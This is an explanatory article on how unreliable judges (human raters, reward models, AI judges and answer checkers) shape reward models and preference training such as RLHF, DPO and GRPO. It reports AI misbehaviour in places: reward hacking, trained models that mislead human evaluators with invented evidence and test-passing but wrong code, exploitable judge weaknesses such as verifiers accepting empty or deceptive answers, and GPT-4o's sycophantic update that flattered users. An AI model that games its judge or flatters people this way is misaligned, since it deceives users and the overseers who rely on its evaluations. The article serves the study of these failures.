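# How the reliability of judges limits reward models and preference-based training

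## How does a judge's verdict become a training signal?

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word across a large body of text. A pretrained model can continue almost any document but often answers questions badly, so developers train it further on verdicts about its answers. The model writes an answer, a judge marks it, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the approved ones more likely. This is preference-based training if the verdicts express the preferences of people or of some stand-in for them. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and a second model learns to predict their choices.

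In practice, verdicts contain many mistakes. These mistakes affect the finished model only through the calculation that turns verdicts into training updates, and that calculation differs between training methods.

### Policies, judges and rubrics

Researchers call the model in training the *policy*, a reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions. Here an action is a whole answer. The *judge* gives the verdicts, and may be a paid human rater, a *reward model*, an *AI judge* or a *verifier*. A reward model has learned from comparisons between answers to score any answer numerically. An AI judge is a language model prompted or fine-tuned to grade or compare answers. A verifier returns only accept or reject, usually after comparing the answer with a reference solution or running tests on a program.

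Verifiers suit mathematics and code, where a known solution or a test can show whether an answer is correct. For open-ended tasks, developers have turned to *rubrics*, which are lists of weighted criteria, written for one prompt, that a judge checks one by one (*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, 2026). *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formula. An AI judge reads the prompt, the answer and a single criterion, and returns true or false. The reward is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total of the positive weights.

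Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for the right dose, 3 for a warning about side effects, and −4 for recommending a drug the patient cannot take. An answer that meets only the first criterion scores 5/8, or about 0.63. If the judge mistakes a vague remark in that answer for the warning, it scores 1.

### From comparisons to a reward model

The classic method turns human rankings into pairwise comparisons. OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT, an early family of models that follow instructions. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), human labelers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs, each of which records which answer ranked higher.

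To turn comparisons into scores, the reward model needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is an answer's score. If answers A and B have equal scores, a labeler is equally likely to prefer either. If A scores 1 point higher, the labeler has a 73% chance of preferring it, and if A scores 2 points higher, the chance is 88%. A's score minus B's is the logarithm of the odds that the labeler prefers A. Training adjusts r to minimise −log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser)), averaged over the pairs.

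This loss weighs surprising verdicts more heavily than expected ones. If the reward model already scores A 2 points above B, a verdict for A widens the gap with a gradient of size 0.12, while a verdict for B narrows it with one of size 0.88. These effects balance when A wins 88% of the comparisons. At this gap, a mistaken verdict for B therefore counts about seven times as much as a correct verdict for A.

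Once the reward model is trained, reinforcement learning begins. The policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (for InstructGPT, proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts to train InstructGPT's reward model and another 31,000 for reinforcement learning. The second set had no human labels, so in this stage the labelers' preferences shaped the policy only through what the reward model had generalised from them.

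### The KL penalty and where it leads

Left to raise the score without limit, a policy may drift into kinds of text on which the reward model has had no training and its scores mean little. Developers hold it back with a *KL penalty*, a cost for moving away from the starting policy. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of log(π(y) / π₀(y)), where π(y) is the probability the policy now gives to answer y and π₀(y) the probability it gave at the start. Training then maximises

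average reward − β × KL divergence

with β setting the strength of the penalty.

This objective has an exact solution. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it in a few lines: add the condition that probabilities sum to one, differentiate with respect to π(y), set the result to zero, and rearrange to get log π(y) = log π₀(y) + r(y)/β + a constant. Hence

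π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

The best policy under the penalty is the starting policy, reweighted by the judge's scores. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* points out that this best policy depends jointly on the reward, the starting model and the regularisation, so the judge alone does not determine it.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and the starting policy gives the good one 10% of the time and the bad one 90%. If the judge scores them 1 and 0, the optimal policy gives the good answer 23% of the time at β = 1, 45% at β = 0.5 and 99.96% at β = 0.1. If the judge scores them equally, the good answer stays at 10% for every β. If the judge reverses the scores, it falls to about 4% at β = 1. The penalty also determines how much a small scoring error changes the policy. At β = 0.1, overrating an answer by 0.1 multiplies its odds relative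 to any other answer by e, about 2.7.

### Training on comparisons directly

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this solution to do away with the separate reward model. Rearranged, it gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(y) = β log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the prompt's own term cancels. What remains is a loss that applies to the policy itself:

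−log sigmoid( β log(π(winner) / π₀(winner)) − β log(π(loser) / π₀(loser)) )

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on verdicts without a separate reward model. In its basic form, developers sample pairs of answers from the starting model, collect a verdict on each pair, and train the policy on this fixed collection. Each step raises the probability of winners relative to losers. As in reward model training, a pair counts for more when the scores, here implicit in the policy, put it in the wrong order. At the first step every pair has the same weight, because the policy still equals the starting model and all implicit scores are zero. Later, a mislabelled pair that contradicts what the policy has learned causes a large update directly to the policy's weights.

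In basic DPO, the judge can be a person or an AI, but it does not judge the answers the policy learns to write during training.

### Fresh verdicts, eight at a time

Reinforcement learning with a verifier or an AI judge has no such gap, because the judge scores new answers throughout training. InstructGPT's reward model also scored new answers during its PPO stage. Many recent experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. PPO normally trains an extra model, about as large as the policy, to estimate the score to expect for a prompt. GRPO replaces that estimate with the average score of several answers to the same prompt.

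One round goes as follows. The policy writes a group of answers to a prompt. The judge scores each. The algorithm converts each score into an *advantage*:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Every token (word or piece of a word) gets the whole answer's advantage, so a wrong verdict on the final result also makes any sound reasoning that led to it less likely. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question, but eight are enough to show the mechanism.

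Suppose a verifier marks eight answers, A to H, of which only A and B are correct. If it makes no mistakes, A and B score 1 and the other six score 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives the training signal, which is 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73 for A and B and −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58 for each of the other six.

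| | No mistakes | C wrongly accepted | B wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group mean | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Standard deviation | 0.433 | 0.484 | 0.331 |
| A (correct) | +1.73 | +1.29 | +2.65 |
| B (correct) | +1.73 | +1.29 | −0.38 |
| C (wrong) | −0.58 | +1.29 | −0.38 |
| D, E, F, G, H (wrong), each | −0.58 | −0.77 | −0.38 |
| Average of correct minus average of wrong | 2.31 | 1.72 | 1.51 |

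A single verifier error changes the advantage of every answer in the group. If the verifier accepts C by mistake, training encourages C instead of discouraging it, the advantages of A and B shrink by a quarter, and D to H receive larger penalties. If it rejects B by mistake, A's advantage grows by half, because success now appears rarer in the group. If it rejected both A and B, all eight scores would be equal and GRPO would set every advantage to zero, so the model would learn nothing from the group, whatever its answers contained. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) explicitly states the convention of setting advantages to zero when all scores are equal.

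The standard deviation here divides by the number of answers. Some code divides by one fewer, as *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports for its own runs. Doing so here would shrink all the advantages above by about 6% without changing the pattern.

Graded scores behave the same way. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a group with six scores of 0.8, one of 0.6 and one of 0. The six tied answers each get +0.47, so the signal doesn't distinguish the best of them from the worst. Dividing by the standard deviation also erases the overall size of the gaps between scores. If a judge gives seven answers 0.80 and one 0.81, the last gets +2.65, exactly as if the scores had been 0 and 1, so trivial noise in a judge's scoring can produce a full-strength signal. A later variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that hard questions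 with only a few correct answers among many wrong ones then count for less. A judge's mistakes would still affect the other answers in the group, because they would still shift the mean.

Adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt has no effect on training. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves this for GRPO, and Rafailov and colleagues prove the matching result for the Bradley-Terry model and the KL-penalised optimum. A judge can therefore be far too generous without harming training, provided it is equally generous to all answers to the same prompt.

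GRPO also includes a KL penalty, but the policy it converges to does not follow the exponential formula given above. Vojnovic and Yun attribute the difference to GRPO's division by the standard deviation and its method of estimating the penalty, and show that changing both restores the formula. For GRPO as published, the formula indicates the direction in which training shifts the policy but does not predict the result exactly.

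### Names for the mistakes

A judge that accepts or rejects answers can make two kinds of error. Its *false positive rate* is the share of bad answers it accepts, which is 20% if it passes 20 of 100 wrong solutions. Its *false negative rate* is the share of good answers it rejects, which is 10% if it fails 10 of 100 correct ones. *Youden's J* is the share of good answers accepted minus the share of bad answers accepted, here 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge that accepts 30% of good answers and 30% of bad ones has a J of 0, and its verdicts give no information about which answers are good.

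*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) interprets J as the factor by which a judge shrinks a real difference between models. If one model answers well 60% of the time and another 50%, the judge just described accepts 62% and 55% of their answers, so a real gap of 10 points is measured as 7. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) finds the same factor in GRPO, where the average advantage of good answers exceeds that of bad ones by J divided by the standard deviation of the scores. In the bottom row of the table, where C is wrongly accepted, J within the group is 1 − 1/6 = 0.83 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so the gap in average advantage is 0.83 / 0.484 = 1.72.

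J can also fall below zero, in which case the judge is more likely to accept a bad answer than a good one. *TRUER* (2026) describes a training method that treats the policy's most common answer as correct. If 18 of 32 answers agree on a wrong result, 10 are right, and 4 are wrong in other ways, the majority vote accepts 18 of the 22 wrong answers and none of the right ones, so J is −0.82. Each of the 18 gets an advantage of +0.88, and each correct answer gets −1.13.

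Two judges with the same error rates can still err in different ways. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error *random* if its probability depends only on whether the answer is good or bad, and *systematic* if it depends on the specific prompt and answer. A grader who accidentally enters the wrong verdict one time in twenty makes random errors. A checker that rejects "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2" makes a systematic error, and will repeat it whenever that format appears. Random errors keep the same rates throughout training, but the rates of systematic errors can change because the policy can learn to write more or less of whatever triggers them.

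In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) call a systematic false positive *exploitable* if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. For example, if a judge accepts any answer that opens with "Certainly!", the error is exploitable when the policy sometimes opens that way. Accepting any answer in Latin is also a systematic error, but it isn't exploitable if the policy never writes in Latin, because training has no such answers to reinforce.

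These terms come from work on verifiers and apply less precisely to comparisons, because a rater who picks the worse of two answers makes both mistakes at once, rejecting a good answer and approving a bad one. The error is random if the rater misclicked and systematic if the rater always picks the longer answer. The usual summary measure for a reward model is *accuracy*, the share of pairs it ranks correctly.

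All of these definitions compare the judge's verdicts with the correct ones, and which verdicts are correct depends on what the developers want. Gupta and Joshi give the example of a correct result reached by faulty reasoning. Accepting it is right if only the result matters, but a false positive if the reasoning matters too. Experiments usually treat the verdicts of a stronger or independent *reference judge* as correct, though it can also be wrong. The *training reward*, which is the score from the judge used in training, can rise while the reference judge's score stays flat or falls. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when the training reward rises and real quality fails to keep up.

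### The claim to test

Two answers with equal scores keep the relative odds they had under the starting policy. If all the answers in a GRPO group have equal scores, every advantage is zero, and adding the same reward to every answer has no effect because it cancels out of all the formulas. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures the differences between scores with *reward variance*, which is half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers drawn from the policy. Reward variance is zero when the judge gives every likely answer the same score, however much those answers differ in quality.

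The mathematics therefore suggests that training can favour one answer over another only if the judge can tell them apart. The judge may also tell answers apart by features that nobody meant to reward, such as their length or opening word, and the formulas turn those differences into training signal in the same way. The verdicts need not all be right, since a judge who errs one time in three still separates good answers from bad on average. The formulas alone do not show how much unreliability training can tolerate before the final model gets worse.

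## How often do human raters disagree, and what does a reward model learn from them?

Two people comparing the same two answers from a language model pick the same one about 60% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% if they chose at random. A reward model therefore trains on many judgments that another rater would have reversed. Whether this harms the finished model depends on why the raters disagreed, which can't be determined from the agreement rate alone.

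### Agreement in the early datasets and since

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test, gave them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, which took no screening test and produced no training data, agreed slightly more often, at 77.3%. In an earlier project on summaries, researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, so expertise doesn't seem to help much either.

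Anthropic supervised its raters more loosely, largely leaving them to decide what counted as helpful or harmful. It picked them mainly for the quality of their writing, not their judgments. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how these crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. The resulting dataset, HH-RLHF, became a standard one for research on reward models. When Anthropic's researchers later judged some of the same pairs of replies, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, even after Anthropic had discarded every pair on which the worker expressed the weakest possible preference.

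More recent figures are no higher. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for instruction following, collected four judgments per pair from native English speakers with university degrees and approval ratings above 99% on the crowdwork site Prolific. The raters agreed 67.0% of the time on average, ranging from 59.5% to 74.3% depending on the type of task.

Raters who score single answers also disagree. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers scored how well 900 answers supported the user's agency. Agreement between one worker and the average of the others was 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement between OpenAI's o3 model and the human average was 0.58. The researchers read the cases where o3 and the workers differed and tended to side with o3. They suggested that the workers had lacked knowledge or time.

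### What an agreement rate can hide

Suppose every pair has a right answer, and each labeler picks it with probability p, independently of the others. Two labelers then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². InstructGPT's agreement rate of 72.6% corresponds to a p of about 0.84, so about 16% of the labelers' judgments would be wrong.

The same 72.6% agreement would also arise if the labelers always agreed on 45% of the pairs and chose at random on the other 55% because those answers were equally good. It could also arise if 84% of labelers had one taste, 16% had the opposite taste, and everyone reported theirs accurately. No labeler would have made a mistake in either case. Agreement can also make raters look better than they are, since two people who believe the same false claim agree with each other.

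Estimates of the share of wrong labels have the same problem. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined five public datasets with Cleanlab, an open-source tool that flags labels that a model's predictions confidently contradict. Their noise estimate is the fraction of samples flagged.

| Dataset | Who gave the labels | Samples | Estimated noise |
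|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

The gap between 4% and 39% in the table probably reflects the kind of label as well as its quality, so the figure for HH-RLHF may not mean that two in five of its labels are wrong. Each sample is one prompt with one answer, and the 321,600 samples are about twice the 162,000 comparisons that Anthropic reported collecting. Each comparison therefore seems to have supplied two samples, with the preferred answer labelled good and the other labelled bad. The rejected answer may still be good, so a tool that evaluates it alone could reasonably flag its label. For the three datasets with low estimates, Pan and colleagues used ratings of single answers, such as helpfulness from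 0 to 4, which are better suited to checking answers one at a time.

A method that keeps the pairs together gives a lower figure. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order, and averaged their scores. On about 25% of the training pairs, the average score was higher for the answer the human had rejected, even though training had pushed all ten models to score the chosen answer higher.

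Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4 label a separate validation set. Its labels matched the human's on 95.6% of the 500 pairs where the ten models' average most strongly favored the human's choice, and on 16.4% of the 500 where it most strongly favored the other response. Where the average was near zero, GPT-4 agreed with the human 54.4% of the time, little better than chance. At least some of the doubtful labels therefore look like mistakes, while others seem to come from pairs where neither response is clearly better.

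### Slips and close calls

Confusing instructions can cause rating errors. To collect data on harmlessness, Anthropic asked workers to provoke the model into harmful replies and then pick the more harmful of two. In early trials, workers instead had to pick the less harmful reply while still trying to provoke harm. Some found this confusing, and it often led to errors in the data.

In other cases the two answers barely differ. When one HH-RLHF user asked for help setting up an outdoor running routine, one reply asked what kind of running interested them and the other asked what kind of program they wanted. Wang and colleagues' ten reward models scored the two replies 0.003 points apart on average. Close comparisons may become more common as models improve. Anthropic found that its reward models were less accurate when both answers scored highly, though it noted that they had also been trained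 on fewer such answers.

A reward model can average out both kinds of disagreement because it learns from thousands of judgments. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's largest reward model agreed with the company's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although it was trained only on crowdworkers' judgments.

InstructGPT's reward models predicted their own labelers' choices with 72.4% accuracy, and those labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A reward model might be able to exceed that agreement rate, because a model that always predicts the majority choice adds no errors of its own to the labeler's. If each labeler errs independently on 16% of pairs, such a model would be 84% accurate. But if all the disagreement comes from pairs on which labelers are evenly split, it can't exceed 72.6%.

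### One score for two tastes

Some disagreement would remain even if every rater were careful. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who gave one overall verdict on each pair agreed 61.65% of the time. Agreement rose to 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when the researchers asked about each separately. Part of the original disagreement apparently came from raters weighing the two qualities differently.

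A reward model that gives each answer a single score has to merge raters' different preferences. Suppose 60% of raters always prefer a brief answer to a prompt, 40% always prefer a detailed one, and no one chooses by mistake. Two raters drawn at random agree 52% of the time. The brief answer wins 60 of every 100 comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when its score is log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41 points higher. The reward model would learn the same gap if every rater preferred the brief answer but chose the detailed one by mistake 40% of the time.

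The value 0.41 correctly summarizes the whole group, but no rater in the example has a mild preference for brevity. Anthropic found that this kind of group summary can be accurate in practice. For reward models trained only on its helpfulness data, score gaps closely matched the rates at which raters preferred one answer to the other.

Reinforcement learning can then turn a modest majority preference into a policy that almost always gives the majority's answer. If the starting policy gives each answer half the time, the optimal policy under the KL penalty gives the brief one 60% of the time at β = 1, 69% at β = 0.5 and 98% at β = 0.1. In the last case, two users in five almost always get the answer they like less, even though the reward model has predicted the raters' split perfectly. The reward model could serve both groups only if the prompt showed which kind of user was asking.

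Counting wins also leaves out how strongly raters prefer one answer to another. The brief answer may be useless to the 40% who prefer the detailed one, while the detailed answer only mildly bores the rest. Anthropic's interface let workers state how strongly they preferred a reply, but the company gave every comparison it kept the same weight.

OpenAI tested whether its reward models could predict the preferences of people whose ratings they weren't trained on. It split its labelers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% for labelers in the training groups and only slightly lower, 69.6%, for those in the held-out group. All the labelers had passed the same screening, so the result is weak evidence about users in general.

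### What cleaning the data achieves

If some labels are wrong or uninformative, removing or correcting them should produce a better reward model. Wang and colleagues sorted HH-RLHF by how strongly their ten models agreed with the human's choice, then trained a new reward model on each tenth of the data. On the validation set, the models trained on the lowest two tenths did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. Flipping the labels in the lowest two tenths made them useful training data, which suggests that many of those labels had been backwards. However, GPT-4 had cleaned the validation labels, so the test partly measures agreement with GPT-4.

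Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, tested how the choice of preference data affects the trained policy. They sorted pairs by how large and how unstable the reward model's loss was during training, then trained separate reward models on different groups, each half the size of the dataset. They used each reward model to train a policy, and GPT-4 compared the policy's answers with reference answers. The policy based on the half with low, steady losses won 40.7% of comparisons on helpfulness and 64.3% on harmlessness, while the policy based on the full dataset won 32.0% and 40.3%.

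Their cleaning method trains two reward models side by side. In each batch, each model selects the pairs whose labels best match its predictions, and the other model trains on them. This makes a model less likely to reinforce its own errors by choosing data that fits them. With no artificial noise added, the method set aside a fifth of each batch and raised accuracy on RewardBench, a separate test of reward models, from 66.5% to 77.6% for models trained on HH-RLHF. For models trained on Skywork, a more carefully curated dataset, accuracy rose only from 83.9% to 86.2%. Pan and colleagues also propose a filter, but they tested it on labels they had deliberately flipped in the three datasets with the lowest noise estimates, so their results provide little evidence about natural disagreement.

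These methods can flag a minority preference as an error. In the example above, every verdict from the 40% contradicts the reward model's prediction. Removing or flipping those verdicts would leave a unanimous vote for the brief answer, and the learned gap would grow far beyond 0.41. The methods are also likely to miss errors that most raters share, because they treat the dominant pattern in the data as correct.

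### Wrong answers that raters believe

Anthropic told its raters that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to check many facts, and they often preferred replies with broken web links. Its reward models showed a similar weakness in a separate test, where they scored a fluent account of US presidential elections much higher than a reply that admitted not knowing, even though the account gave the total number of electors as 270 instead of 538. Anthropic's staff wrote that example, so it may have differed from anything in the training data.

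Raters can also favour agreement with the user over accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes an analysis of Anthropic's data in which Sharma and colleagues found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether training makes such errors more common, using two tasks with known correct answers. In QuALITY, a model chooses between two answers to a question about a long passage and argues for its choice. In APPS, it writes a program.

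For QuALITY, one policy was trained against a reward model built from human judgments of similar arguments, and another against a general reward model built from votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers. For APPS, a program received the reward if it passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that human evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

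People then judged the models' answers from before and after training, on 250 questions per task. For QuALITY, 35 evaluators had the passage and three minutes per question. For APPS, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Evaluators didn't know which model had produced an answer, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

| | QuALITY, task-specific reward model | QuALITY, general reward model | APPS |
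|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Share of human verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Human false positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, evaluators approved more of the model's answers, but correctness barely changed. Wen and colleagues measured the rise in the false positive rate only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise isn't due to a change in which questions it failed. The trained models invented more convincing evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers, and wrote less readable programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models improved and misled people far less often.

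*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports that the original study's code cut passages averaging about 5,000 tokens to roughly 480 before they reached the policy. By GPT-4o's estimate, this left 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable. The reward models received none of the passage, so they had little basis for telling right answers from wrong ones but could still reward arguments that sounded convincing. In the replication, each trained policy chose a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

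Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, this time giving both models the full passage, switching from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and having the policy reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they removed the passage but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and the reward hacking did not return. The missing passage therefore explains why the policy couldn't learn the task, but it doesn't fully explain the reward hacking in the original run.

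The original study's first author defended the missing passages by saying that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the full story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other aids. Chandna's team did not repeat the human evaluation. The code had also cut off about a third of the prompts for the programming model, which the team did not retrain.

Even so, people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, so training against a judge that can't check the facts can produce answers that also mislead people who can check them. The experiment is poor evidence of how often this happens when the judge has the information it needs.

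### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, user approval helped push GPT-4o in a direction OpenAI didn't want. OpenAI rolled out an update to the model in ChatGPT from April 24 to 25. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and began a full rollback on Monday.

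The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A small change in weighting can reverse which answer gets the higher reward. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the primary signal and 3 points higher on user feedback. If user feedback makes up 20% of the total reward and the primary signal makes up the rest, the frank answer scores 0.2 points higher overall, but raising the share of user feedback to 30% puts the flattering answer ahead by the same amount.

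OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs data. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and the company thought each change might have contributed. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said that no single default personality could suit all of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users.

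OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and its other automated evaluations generally looked good. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, but the model had been trained partly to win user approval, so the trial was poorly suited to exposing flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

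## What mistakes do AI judges and automatic checkers make?

Human raters are expensive, and they sometimes approve answers they can't check. Developers therefore use programs and language models to judge many answers, but these also make mistakes.

Whether a judge tends to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones depends mostly on how it checks them. A program that compares answers with a key tends to reject correct answers in unfamiliar wording. A test suite accepts faulty programs that fail only in cases it doesn't test. A language model that grades answers tends to accept too many, and features such as order, length and tone can change its verdict.

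### Answer checkers reject unfamiliar wording

A rule-based checker extracts the final answer, converts it to a standard form and compares it with the answer key. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three such checkers for mathematics. They took 1,000 questions from each of four training datasets, had several models answer them, and used GPT-4o to decide which answers matched the key. On a sample of 1,000 answers, GPT-4o's verdicts agreed closely with those of two human annotators.

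When the automatic checkers graded answers from a strong reasoning model, more than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct. But they accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, 78% on one of the harder datasets, and less than 60% on general science questions. For example, a checker may fail to match "180 minutes" with "3 hours". *TinyV* (2025) identifies ordinary language, in either the answer or the key, as the main cause of such rejections. Gupta and Joshi report an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, of which 38.5% were correct.

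The checkers missed more correct answers when stronger models wrote them. Huang and colleagues attribute this to complex questions that only stronger models can solve, because the checkers' rules often fail to recognize correct answers to those questions.

A checker's settings also affect how many correct answers it accepts. Gupta and Joshi report that four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically equivalent to the answer key. Checkers usually err by rejecting correct answers, but some accept wrong ones, such as a checker that accepted answers off by one when the correct number was large. Even a checker that compares answers perfectly can give a wrong verdict if the key is wrong. In one sample of database-query tasks, 62% had annotation errors.

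### Test suites accept what they don't test

The usual judge for code is a set of tests, which tends to err in the opposite direction, by passing incorrect code. HumanEval is a collection of short programming tasks. When researchers gave it 80 times as many tests, measured pass rates fell by up to 28.9%, according to Gupta and Joshi. SWE-bench Verified uses repairs to real software. For 28.5% of the sampled tasks, an automated search found a repair that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

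More tests don't always give better verdicts. The original tests for MBPP, another set of short tasks, accepted 15.3% of base-model programs that an extended suite rejected, but only about half of those programs were wrong. Tests written by language models can also be defective, and 61.9% of those written for software repairs rejected the correct repair.

Formal proof checkers such as Lean can certify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the original problem. A person or model has to translate the problem correctly first.

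### Language models accept too much

A language model can recognise equivalent answers that no rule covers. Huang and colleagues gave several models the answers that a rule-based checker had not accepted. A general reasoning model with 7 billion parameters recognised 59% of the correct ones, and 79% of the answers it accepted were right. A smaller model fine-tuned for checking recognised 86% of the correct ones, and 90% of the answers it accepted were right.

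Language models are more flexible checkers than fixed rules, but they produce more false positives. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, in which a rule-based checker had a false negative rate of 10.4% and no false positives. A language model had 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. Youden's J was therefore about 0.90 for the rules and 0.50 for the language model. A checker can combine the strengths of both by consulting the language model only when the rules reject an answer. In Huang and colleagues' tests, this raised the share of correct answers accepted by about 3 percentage points, and more than 98% of accepted answers were still correct.

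Some models are more likely to reject a correct answer than to accept a wrong one. In one test, AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, rejected 39.2% of correct answers and accepted 2.0% of wrong ones. The wrong answers in that test were artificially corrupted, so they may have been easier to spot than a policy's own mistakes.

Some AI judges accept answers with no content. Huang and colleagues found that this kind of weakness depends partly on how the judge produces its verdict. *Generative* verifiers write text, often including reasoning, before they decide, while *discriminative* verifiers return a verdict directly. One generative verifier accepted one type of deceptive answer 77.9% of the time. Two discriminative verifiers accepted at most about 1% of the answers in any of the six main types. Larger models tended to be less vulnerable, but models of the same size could still differ.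 Among models with 72 billion parameters, a general model accepted 1.2% of deceptive answers on average, and a model specialized in mathematics accepted 12.0%.

### Order matters less than it did, except in close calls

Open-ended questions usually have no answer key, so many judges compare two answers instead. A judge with *position bias* favours whichever answer appears in a particular place. Researchers detect this by showing the judge the same pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If the judge picks the first answer both times, it has chosen two different winners, so at least one verdict is wrong.

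Some judges also change their verdict when they receive the same prompt again. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) subtracts these changes to isolate the effect of answer order. On 439 pairs of answers, on topics from code to role play, reversing the order changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts for each of five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. For two judges from 2024, it changed 37 and 21 in 100.

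The order of the answers still affects a judge's choice when they are similar in quality. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models summarise 200 newspaper articles about science and kept the summaries to nearly the same length. Four AI judges, mostly from 2025, then picked the better summary in each pair. Reversing the order changed the winner in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. The judges usually favoured the summary closest to the article in the prompt, whether it came first or second.

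Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges choose by position when they detect no clear difference in quality. However, the pairs on which judges changed their verdicts when the order was reversed were barely more similar than the others. Letting judges declare a tie, and having them consider one criterion at a time before deciding, reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%.

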